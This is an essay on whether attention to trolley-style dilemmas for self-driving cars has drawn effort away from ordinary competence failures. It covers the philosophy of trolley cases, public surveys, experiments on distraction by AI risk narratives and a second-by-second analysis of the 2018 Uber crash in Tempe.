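# Whether Dramatic Ethical Dilemmas Distract from Ordinary Competence Failures in AI Safety

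## Trolley cases, competence failures and the charge of distraction

In a self-driving car, sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Since the early 2010s, philosophers, psychologists and journalists have argued over how such a car should act when it cannot avoid hurting someone. A common example is the tunnel problem, which the philosopher Jason Millar set out in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A passenger is riding in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a tunnel, a child tries to run across, trips, and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the entrance and kill the passenger.

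A self-driving car might approach a woman crossing a quiet road at night, with enough room to stop, and hit her because its software never identifies her as a pedestrian.

Nobody in that second story faces a dilemma. The story resembles what happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a woman. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the vehicle's software had never correctly classified her. Critics say that fascination with cases like the tunnel has drawn attention away from failures like the one in Tempe. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* puts the complaint strongly, saying that the focus on this one ethical problem "seems to blind experts and practitioners alike" to others.

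### The trolley problem and the trolley case

The tunnel problem descends from a puzzle in Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The British philosopher Philippa Foot was examining the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. She compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where it will kill five workmen or switch to one where it will kill one. In the second, rioters hold five hostages and demand that a judge produce the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, but he could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

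The driver and the judge can each save five people by killing one. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most people would be appalled if the judge made the same choice. She explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties to refrain from injuring people from positive duties to help them. In her view, the driver faces a conflict between negative duties because he will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help others, and the duty to help is generally less strict than the duty not to injure.

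In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged that answer. She replaced the judge with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs. She then gave the driver's choice to a bystander, who can throw a switch to send the trolley towards the one workman after the driver faints. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. So if killing one is worse than letting five die, he must not throw the switch, yet Thomson thought that he plainly may. She therefore asked why the bystander may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate.

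Thomson tested the reply that the surgeon uses his victim, whereas the bystander could save the five just as well if the lone workman vanished. She imagined the side track bending back towards the five, so that only the workman's body stops the trolley. The bystander now needs him, yet a bit of extra track hardly seems to make a large moral difference. Thomson eventually decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article on that change of mind, argues that her new position is also mistaken, and the puzzle remains unsolved.

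The trolley problem is the question of why people judge similar-looking cases differently. Nyholm (2023) uses the phrase in this sense in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, though much of the writing on self-driving cars uses it for any single dilemma involving a crash.

A trolley case is one such dilemma taken alone. It is an idealised choice that meets three conditions:

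1. A collision is unavoidable.
2. The agent controls who suffers the harm.
3. The outcome of each option is certain, so the agent is choosing between results and not between risks.

The tunnel problem meets all three by stipulation. Relaxing the third makes it a different problem. The transport researcher Noah Goodall points out in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that a real car might swerve as far as it could without striking the wall, giving the child a chance to scramble clear. He treats this as a probabilistic compromise that the thought experiment rules out. Foot knew that the certainty was artificial. She wrote that the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on, but she set the possibility aside because she was testing a principle about intention, and uncertainty would have made the test less clear.

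The distinction between a trolley case and the trolley problem matters because they have different uses. When Robohub, the robotics site that carried Millar's article, polled its readers, 64% of just over 110 respondents wanted the car to drive straight on and kill the child, according to its *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die*. That sample is small and self-selected, but even a perfect survey would only give a verdict on one trolley case. It could not address the trolley problem, which needs at least two cases and a reason for treating them differently. Millar cared less about the verdict than about who had the authority to give it. He likened the passenger's position to that of a patient making an end-of-life decision, and argued that designers should not settle such matters on everyone's behalf.

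### How an automated driving system works

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. Uber's system is a convenient example of the older, modular design because the NTSB documented its components.

The car first sensed its surroundings with a lidar unit, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, along with eight radars and eleven cameras. Software combined their data to detect objects and classify each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It also tracked them, linking successive detections of the same object to work out its speed and heading. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, describes tracking as giving each object a consistent identifier over time. In practice, classification and tracking run side by side.

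Uber's software next predicted each object's path from its past positions and a presumed goal, which depended on how the object was classified. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. A classification error could therefore cause the software to treat a walking person as a fixed object. If an object's predicted path crossed the car's, the planner then changed the car's speed or course, and the last step carried out the new plan through the steering, throttle and brakes.

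Many newer systems merge these steps. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) trace the move to "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. Tesla made the change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Nebot and Berrio Perez count easier debugging among the advantages of the modular design. An end-to-end network can still miss a pedestrian, and it is presumably harder to tell which step went wrong when one network does all of them.

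Driver assistance is a different category from ADS in law and in practice. It steers and brakes while a human must keep watching the road. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, separates the two using the levels of automation set by the engineering society SAE. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* classes Level 2 systems as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as ADS. The category does not depend on how well the car drives. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised systems meant to handle an entire city trip, including junctions, which are still driver assistance because the person in the seat has to be ready to take over at once. Uber's car is a slightly less clear case because its ADS was still under development and the company relied on a human operator to step in when it failed.

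### What counts as a competence failure

A competence failure is a failure to do the intended task. When a self-driving car fails in this way, people broadly agree on what it should have done. In a trolley case, the car works perfectly, but people disagree about what it should do.

Perception covers detecting, classifying and tracking objects from sensor data. It fails when, for example, the software mistakes a child crouching at the kerb for a litter bin. Reliability means performing a task correctly and consistently across repeated runs and changed conditions. A car has a reliability failure if it stops for the same parked lorry on nineteen approaches but drives into it on the twentieth, when the sun is low, even if its average performance looks good.

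Calibration is less familiar. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches actual frequency, so that about 90% of the events to which it gives 90% happen. Goodall describes a situation in which this matters a great deal. A car must decide whether to change lanes. It is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, puts the chance that she will run into the road at 70%, and is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. Suppose that the blind spot is clear on only 90% of the occasions when the software reports 98%. The car will then pull out into another vehicle's space once in ten such manoeuvres, five times as often as its estimate implies, and the later steps will not reveal the error, however carefully they are carried out.

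Failures of human supervision belong on the list too. A driver or test operator who should be watching the road may be looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash.

### The distraction argument

The charge against dilemmas concerns where effort goes, so it needs some measure of effort well spent. Risk analysis supplies one in expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its magnitude. In Goodall's illustration, a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people carries an expected loss of one life. Effort is misallocated if moving one unit of it elsewhere would prevent more expected harm. Write D(x) for the expected harm that x units of work on dilemmas prevent, and C(y) for the expected harm that y units of work on competence prevent. Dilemmas are getting too much when

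C(y + 1) − C(y) > D(x) − D(x − 1).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a year of one researcher's time on dilemmas has a 1% chance of preventing 20 deaths, which is 0.2 expected deaths prevented. The same year spent on detecting pedestrians at night has a 10% chance of preventing 5, or 0.5 expected deaths prevented. The researcher should then switch to detection. But if thousands of engineers are already working on detection, one more might prevent only 0.01 expected deaths, and the researcher should stay with dilemmas, even though poor detection still causes far more deaths in total. The choice depends on what the next unit of effort would achieve, and the size of the whole problem is at best a rough guide to that. The definition also assumes that effort can move between problems, but a moral philosopher can't simply take up a lidar engineer's work.

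The distraction argument claims that attention to dilemmas takes effort from competence failures whose repair would prevent more harm. It rests on four premises:

1. Dilemmas take a large share of attention.
2. This reduces work on competence.
3. Competence failures cause most of the preventable harm.
4. Work on dilemmas yields little.

Many scholars claim that trolley cases get most of the attention in discussions of autonomous vehicles. Testing this means counting what share of articles, papers and citations concern them. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, write that the programming of cars for accident scenarios has dominated both public and academic discussion. Nyholm collects headlines from 2015 to 2019 and sees in them something like a hype cycle, from the "creepy trolley problem" to experts who want trolley dilemmas kept out of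 policy. But he chose the headlines to illustrate a trend, so they don't show what share of coverage trolley cases received.

The claim that attention to trolley cases reduces work on competence is much harder to establish, because it requires evidence of what the same people or money would otherwise have done. That evidence could come from budgets, staffing, engineers' testimony, or a decline in other work as dilemma research grew. Critics also disagree about what has suffered. *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* calls for more discussion of machine perception and classification, which is close to competence, but also of data privacy, which is not. Goodall worries that opponents can use trolley cases, which are easy to ridicule, to dismiss all research on vehicle ethics as a waste. If he is right, trolley cases harm research on vehicle ethics but not an engineer's work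 on a faulty classifier. The distraction argument needs evidence that trolley cases crowded out work on competence, not just other moral questions.

Crash investigations are the best evidence for the claim about harm, because they reconstruct what failed and in what order. Crash totals are weaker evidence. NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, but it does not adjust the counts for miles driven, and it warns that makers of driver-assistance systems may never learn of some crashes. Showing that the harm was preventable also requires identifying a feasible repair that would have averted the crash or made it less severe.

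The claim that dilemma work yields little depends on whether it has led to laws, guidelines, design rules or ideas that engineers could use. Goodall is a critic of such work, but he defends dilemmas as a quick test of a proposed rule. A car that always minimised harm would, if forced to hit one of two motorcyclists, aim for the one wearing a helmet. Many people would find that unfair, so the example exposes a flaw in the rule even if no such crash ever happens. Nyholm goes further and thinks the comparison with trolley cases can hardly fail to be useful, since even listing the differences helps to show what matters in real crashes. That may well be true, but a handful of good papers could supply that benefit, so it is compatible with the claim that dilemma work yields little.

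"Attention" also covers three different things. Public attention is what readers and voters give a topic. Research effort is the time, grants and journal space that philosophers, psychologists and other academics devote to it. Engineering effort is the hours that developers put into sensors, software, testing and operator training. A count of newspaper stories is direct evidence only of public attention, and a count of philosophy papers only of research effort. One can affect another, for instance if a worried public presses a regulator whose rules then change what engineers work on, but that effect has to be shown. Attention to dilemmas could also help safety. The psychologists and economists behind the largest survey of such cases argue, in Nyholm's account, that people will refuse automated cars whose behaviour in a crash they find unacceptable, and so will forgo whatever safety those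 cars could offer.

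## How much attention the dilemmas took, and whether it cost other work

### Two studies that made the dilemmas famous

Philosophers were already writing about trolley cases and automated cars when psychologists began surveying large numbers of people about them. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys with a total of 1,928 American participants. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

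In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in another survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. When asked about buying a car, participants who imagined riding with a relative gave a median likelihood of 50 out of 100 for one that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a car that the law required to minimise casualties.

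Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan describe a social dilemma in which people would like everyone else's car to save the greatest number, but would each prefer to ride in one that puts its passengers first. They warn that a law requiring self-sacrifice could therefore lead to more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a self-sacrifice rule would prevent ten more. If the rule delayed adoption by one year, it would take a century to make up for the 1,000 extra deaths. If this argument is right, research on dilemmas could matter a great deal for safety even if cars almost never face one, which counts against dismissing it as a distraction.

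But the argument depends on buyers caring about dilemmas when they choose a car, and the surveys can't establish that. Participants answered just after imagining a car that would kill them, sometimes along with a family member. An actual buyer may never think about that possibility. Bonnefon and colleagues expected the emotional force of such cases to give them "broad public exposure and a disproportionate weight" in decisions about the cars. If they were right, some of the reluctance they measured may come from publicity about the dilemmas, which their own work increased.

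Their next project drew far more attention to the dilemmas. In June 2016 they and colleagues launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. A session had 13 dilemmas. The software varied the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. It also varied whether the car had to swerve to save them, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

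*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. It estimated how much each of the nine factors changed a character's chance of being spared, averaging over everything else in the scene. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The difference in the chance of being spared between young and old was 0.49, so when a scene set one against the other, players spared the young about three times in four. Preferences for sparing women over men, or pedestrians over passengers, were much weaker.

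The 130 countries with enough players fell into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the one made up largely of Latin American countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their players were self-selected and may not represent their countries' populations, and that it was "technologically unrealistic" to assume a car could determine with certainty who everyone was and who would die. Because every decision was a trolley case with known outcomes, the results don't show how people would want a car to handle a 10% risk.

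They argue that even if such crashes hardly ever happen, people need to agree beforehand on how a car should resolve them, and that the right answer does not depend on how often they occur. That seems correct about the content of a rule, but it doesn't help with priorities, because the number of deaths a rule prevents depends directly on how often it applies.

### Counting the attention

The best available count comes from Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Google Scholar for pairs of terms such as "driverless" and "ethics", then discarded duplicates and papers that were off the subject or that they could not read in full. More than half of the remaining 238 articles referred to the trolley problem.

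This supports the premise that dilemmas take a large share of attention, at least among people who write about the ethics of these cars. But the count treats an article that mentions trolleys in one passing sentence the same as an article about nothing else. It also includes articles that attack the comparison, though these still take up their authors' time. The researchers looked only at the first five pages of Google Scholar results, which may favour well-known papers, and on this subject those tend to be about dilemmas. The share of articles whose main topic is a trolley case would be a better measure, but nobody seems to have published it.

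Citation counts would also help, but the literature mostly contains impressions. For instance, *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) calls the social dilemma study "probably one of the most cited recently" on whether people will accept autonomous cars, but gives no figure.

The other limitation is that a search for "ethics" and "moral" misses nearly everything that engineers publish. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) sorts the unsolved problems of automated driving into ten areas, including perception, path planning, road infrastructure and human factors. Ethics is another, and the trolley problem is one of three topics within it, alongside accountability and the problem of giving machines suitable values. The paper calls the number of literature reviews on automated driving "breathtaking" and finds that most of them deal with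 technical problems. A review's table of contents is only a rough guide to where a field's effort goes. Still, it looks very much as though dilemmas dominate a small literature and the technical literature is much larger.

Martinho and colleagues collected 86 business and technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that held permits to test automated vehicles in California in June 2020. They read the reports for 21 ethical issues and then checked their reading with a keyword search. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue. No report described a trolley case of the kind philosophers discuss. The closest example came from Nuro, which builds small driverless vehicles that deliver goods such as groceries and carry no passengers. Nuro wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of people ahead of its own contents.

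That is hard to reconcile with the Moral Machine article, which says that car manufacturers are "currently struggling with these moral dilemmas". Martinho and colleagues cite that article as one of several that made such claims without proper substantiation. They point out that their own evidence is limited too, because companies write these reports for investors, customers and regulators. A firm that was privately debating whom its cars should hit would have every reason to leave that out. Thirty-seven of the permit holders contributed no documents. The reports are weak evidence of how engineers spend their time, but they count somewhat against the idea that dilemmas absorbed much engineering effort.

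Press attention is harder to measure. Researchers have coded German newspaper coverage of automated driving for tone and technical detail, but their coding does not show how often dilemmas appeared. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, a teaching page built around the social dilemma study, links to related stories in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Scientific American* and *Popular Mechanics*. In NC State's *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020), an interview about media coverage of the subject, the researcher Allen Coin was asked to name one or two ethical issues raised by everyday AI, and he began with a self-driving car that has lost its brakes and must hit either a child or an adult. Dilemmas were clearly prominent, but without a total count of stories about automated cars, it is impossible to say whether they made up half of the coverage or a twentieth.

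### Why the cases spread, and what critics fear they pushed out

Goodall suspects that journalists favour the trolley problem because many readers already know it, it offers a stark choice between a manageable number of options, its outcomes are certain, and their moral meaning is obvious. He thinks reporters often use it as a stand-in for subtler decisions, in which the harm is uncertain and may not be fatal. Explaining those decisions properly means putting numbers on probabilities and on how bad different injuries are, which is hard to do in a short article.

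This would explain the attention even if nobody thought trolley cases were the most important problem. It also explains Goodall's worry that trolley cases make all of vehicle ethics easy to dismiss. The features that make the cases appealing to journalists are close to the ones critics attack. The cases allow only two options when a driver would usually have more, they fix the outcomes in advance, they give the car perfect knowledge, and hardly any driver can remember being in one.

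Heather Roff, who wrote the Brookings paper, goes further and calls the arrival of the trolley problem "more like a death knell of any serious conversation about ethics" in this area. She thinks it misleads people about the technology, since a real car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty rather than a single choice between known results. She thinks people who picture a moral agent at a switch will overlook more important design choices, such as what objectives engineers give the system. She also suggests that the trolley problem may be just an unsolvable distraction from the question of how safe a car should have to be.

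Roff argues well that the trolley comparison is a poor fit, but she gives no examples of experts who overlooked other problems because they were thinking about trolleys. The academic literature gives her thesis only partial support. Martinho and colleagues found that accountability and meaningful human control had also received considerable attention, and that several scholars had asked their colleagues to turn from trolleys to other issues. Practitioners' company reports frequently discuss sensors, blind spots and testing. Intel and General Motors, for example, both describe how a car should adjust its driving when a parked vehicle or a truck may be hiding a pedestrian.

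### Whether engineering lost anything

The claim that dilemmas reduce work on competence is true only if attention to dilemmas displaced attention or effort that would otherwise have gone to competence. This could happen most simply if the two compete for the same people and money.

There is little sign that the famous studies competed with car engineering for people or money. Bonnefon worked at the Toulouse School of Economics, Shariff in a psychology department in Oregon, and Rahwan at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They acknowledge support from a French research grant, internal University of Oregon funds and the investor Reid Hoffman. They paid participants in the six surveys 25 cents each, roughly $500 in total. The Moral Machine was a bigger project, and its programmers could presumably have written other software, but its researchers came from the Media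 Lab and from departments of psychology, economics and human evolutionary biology. Without the project, carmakers would probably not have had more engineers working on pedestrian detection.

Dilemmas could also have taken up engineers' time if companies had tried to program answers to them. For a system that learns from experience, Roff writes, engineers would first have to decide which answer was right, then build many versions of the dilemma and train the car on them hundreds or perhaps thousands of times. That would divert skilled labour from other work, but Roff offers it as a reason why the approach makes no sense, and she names no company that attempted it.

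Engineering effort does shift, sometimes on a large scale, but the known reasons seem to have little to do with ethical dilemmas. Dong and colleagues report that some major carmakers turned away for a time from high and full automation and concentrated on simpler driver assistance to manage risk and make better use of their research budgets. *Bibliometric and Visualization Analysis of Path Planning and Trajectory Tracking Research*, which covers 2000 to 2025, describes those two subjects as a hot area of research in recent years. We would expect this if dilemmas had diverted little effort from engineering. Technical research might have grown even faster without them, but the critics haven't supplied any evidence that it would have.

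Displacement is much more plausible within ethics. Philosophers who write about automated cars have limited working hours, and their journals have limited pages. Some of their other subjects bear directly on competence. One is meaningful human control, which concerns the conditions under which a person can really be in charge of an automated system. A worry in that literature is that people become less attentive as a system becomes more reliable. A failure of human supervision is a competence failure, so a philosopher who spent three years on trolley cases might have spent them on work that could help prevent one. Nobody knows how much safety was lost in this way. It depends on whether the philosopher would have chosen that topic and whether a company or regulator would have noticed the results.

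### Survey experiments on public concern

Readers may also have a limited capacity for worry, in which case a frightening story about one danger might leave them less worried about others. Nobody seems to have tested this with trolley cases, by showing people the tunnel problem and then asking how much they worry about faulty sensors. But there is a good test of a similar claim about AI. Critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction often say the warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

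Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

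The stories about existential risk raised concern about existential risk. They increased ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the estimated effects on those ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will look significant by luck, so the last column gives their p-values adjusted for this. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

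| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk stories | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

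Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts. The exception is the second experiment's rating of impact, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. That result deserves to be taken seriously, and it makes the article's title sound more definite than its data. But the third experiment was larger and did not repeat it. The 95% confidence interval for the third experiment's estimate, calculated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 lies well outside it. Unlike the third experiment, the second included Britons and asked each person to rate only one statement of each kind, so its result may not have been pure chance.

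*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the study shows that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes made a weaker claim in the University of Zurich press release, saying that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. Her claim fits the evidence better, because the experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect.

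There doesn't seem to be a direct replication yet. In the closest later work, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings are presumably not distracting people much from other concerns. But their aim was to find messages that mobilise the public, not to test whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another.

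### Why public concern does not settle budgets

The sharper versions of the distraction charge are about institutions. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine the effective governance of AI. An experiment with headlines can't test that claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the dispute, interprets Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise, regulatory attention and institutional agendas.

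Part of the difficulty is how the experiments measured concern. A respondent can rate every danger ten out of ten, because a high rating for one doesn't limit the ratings of the others. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, which do force a choice, but their article tests the hypothesis on ratings. A budget always forces a choice. If a transport ministry has ten analysts reviewing crash reports and the minister moves two of them to write guidance on trolley cases, eight are left for the crashes, even if every voter is as worried about faulty sensors as before.

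Alarm about dilemmas can also have the opposite effect. A parliament might respond by paying for twelve analysts instead of ten, and the two new ones might spend most of their time on crash reports. Public concern would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require the ministry's staffing records from before and after the alarm, and some idea of what the minister would have done without it. Nobody on either side of the argument appears to have collected this evidence for automated cars.

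## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

The distraction argument includes claims about attention, and also the claim that competence failures cause most of the preventable harm. One crash can't establish that last claim, but the NTSB documented the Tempe crash in enough detail to show what failed, in what order, and which fixes might have prevented it.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue from the central median towards the right-hand kerb, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching in the right lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. The only person in the car was its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

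### What the software registered

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead of the car. The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's logs. "Static" means the software predicted that the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
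| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object, to its right |
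| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Ends suppression, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Hands over control as Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The car had slowed by about 6 mph in the previous four seconds, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

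Some early accounts differ slightly. Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, listed "unknown object" as the first classification and placed the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact.

### Why the software did not expect her to cross

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions, or tracking history, and its presumed goal. But whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. Direction and speed can't be calculated from a single position, so each time her label switched between "vehicle" and "other", the software lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road and had to rely on her presumed goal.

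None of the goals the software could assign fitted Herzberg. It assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, and it assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" or to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's observed velocity to predict that she would cross elsewhere, but only while it continuously classified her as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking.

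Discarding the history probably doesn't explain everything. According to the table, the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle continuously from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. It had about a second to build up a new history, yet it kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to a bicycle than to the sensor data on her sideways movement. This is an inference, because the NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on more factors than its table includes. The plan at 1.5 seconds was flawed in a related way, because the software classified Herzberg as stationary and planned to pass on her right while she was walking from left to right.

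Jaywalking was a familiar hazard. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained operators to watch for them. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

Even without a correct label, the car could have responded to its own uncertainty. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, argues that such cars need to detect when their perception is inaccurate and try to correct it. It says that because there were no other cars on the road, slowing down to gain time would probably have been safe and would quite likely have saved Herzberg. That seems right, since a label that changes several times in a second is good evidence that the classifier is unsure. Uber's car held its speed while the label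 was changing.

### The one-second delay and the stopping distance

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The rate at which braking increases is called jerk, and limiting it makes the ride smoother. When the software registered an emergency, it held back any braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. It told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. The car sounded no alert when the delay began, so the operator would know to act only if she was already watching the road.

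If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car would brake hard only if doing so within the two limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. An emergency was by definition a situation in which preventing a collision already required exceeding the limits, and a second without braking would bring the car about 20 m closer. Hard braking would therefore still be ruled out unless the hazard had partly cleared or the car had found another path.

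A short calculation shows when the car could have stopped. At 45 mph it was travelling at about 20 m/s. If it could brake at 7 m/s² immediately, its stopping distance would be

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 m.

With the jerk limit, the braking needs 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. During that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and covers

20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.7 m.

It is then travelling at 15.1 m/s and needs another 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 m to stop, about 42 m in total.

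At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m from the point where it hit Herzberg. It could have stopped with over 30 m to spare, without exceeding either limit or triggering the one-second delay. At 2.5 seconds it still had about 50 m, which was enough to stop. It could have stopped within its limits until about 2.1 seconds before impact. The sensors had been detecting Herzberg for 3.5 seconds by then, so late detection can't explain the crash. The software was predicting her path incorrectly.

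At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph and had roughly 23 m left. It could no longer stop in time within its programmed limits, since even braking at 7 m/s² from the first instant would have taken about 27 m. The SUV could physically brake harder than those limits allowed, averaging 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², in police tests on that stretch of road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 m. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so it would probably still have hit her, but if full braking had begun 0.3 seconds later, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph.

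If Uber had only dropped the delay and let the car brake for a softer impact, keeping the jerk limit at 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 34 mph. The 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted would have cut the impact speed to the low twenties. These figures are close to an estimate by an engineer, Dr Humphreys, in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*. He calculated that braking for 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph and given Herzberg a better chance of survival. All of these estimates leave out the extra time a slower car would have given her to get out of its way.

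### The safeguard Uber switched off

Uber's software detected the need for emergency braking. The same page wrongly attributes this to Volvo's system. Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could respond to pedestrians, but both shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies told investigators that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritise one system's commands if both sent them.

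Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo's system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. The SUV would travel about 4 m in that time at its original speed, but much of the difference in outcome must come from what each system did next.

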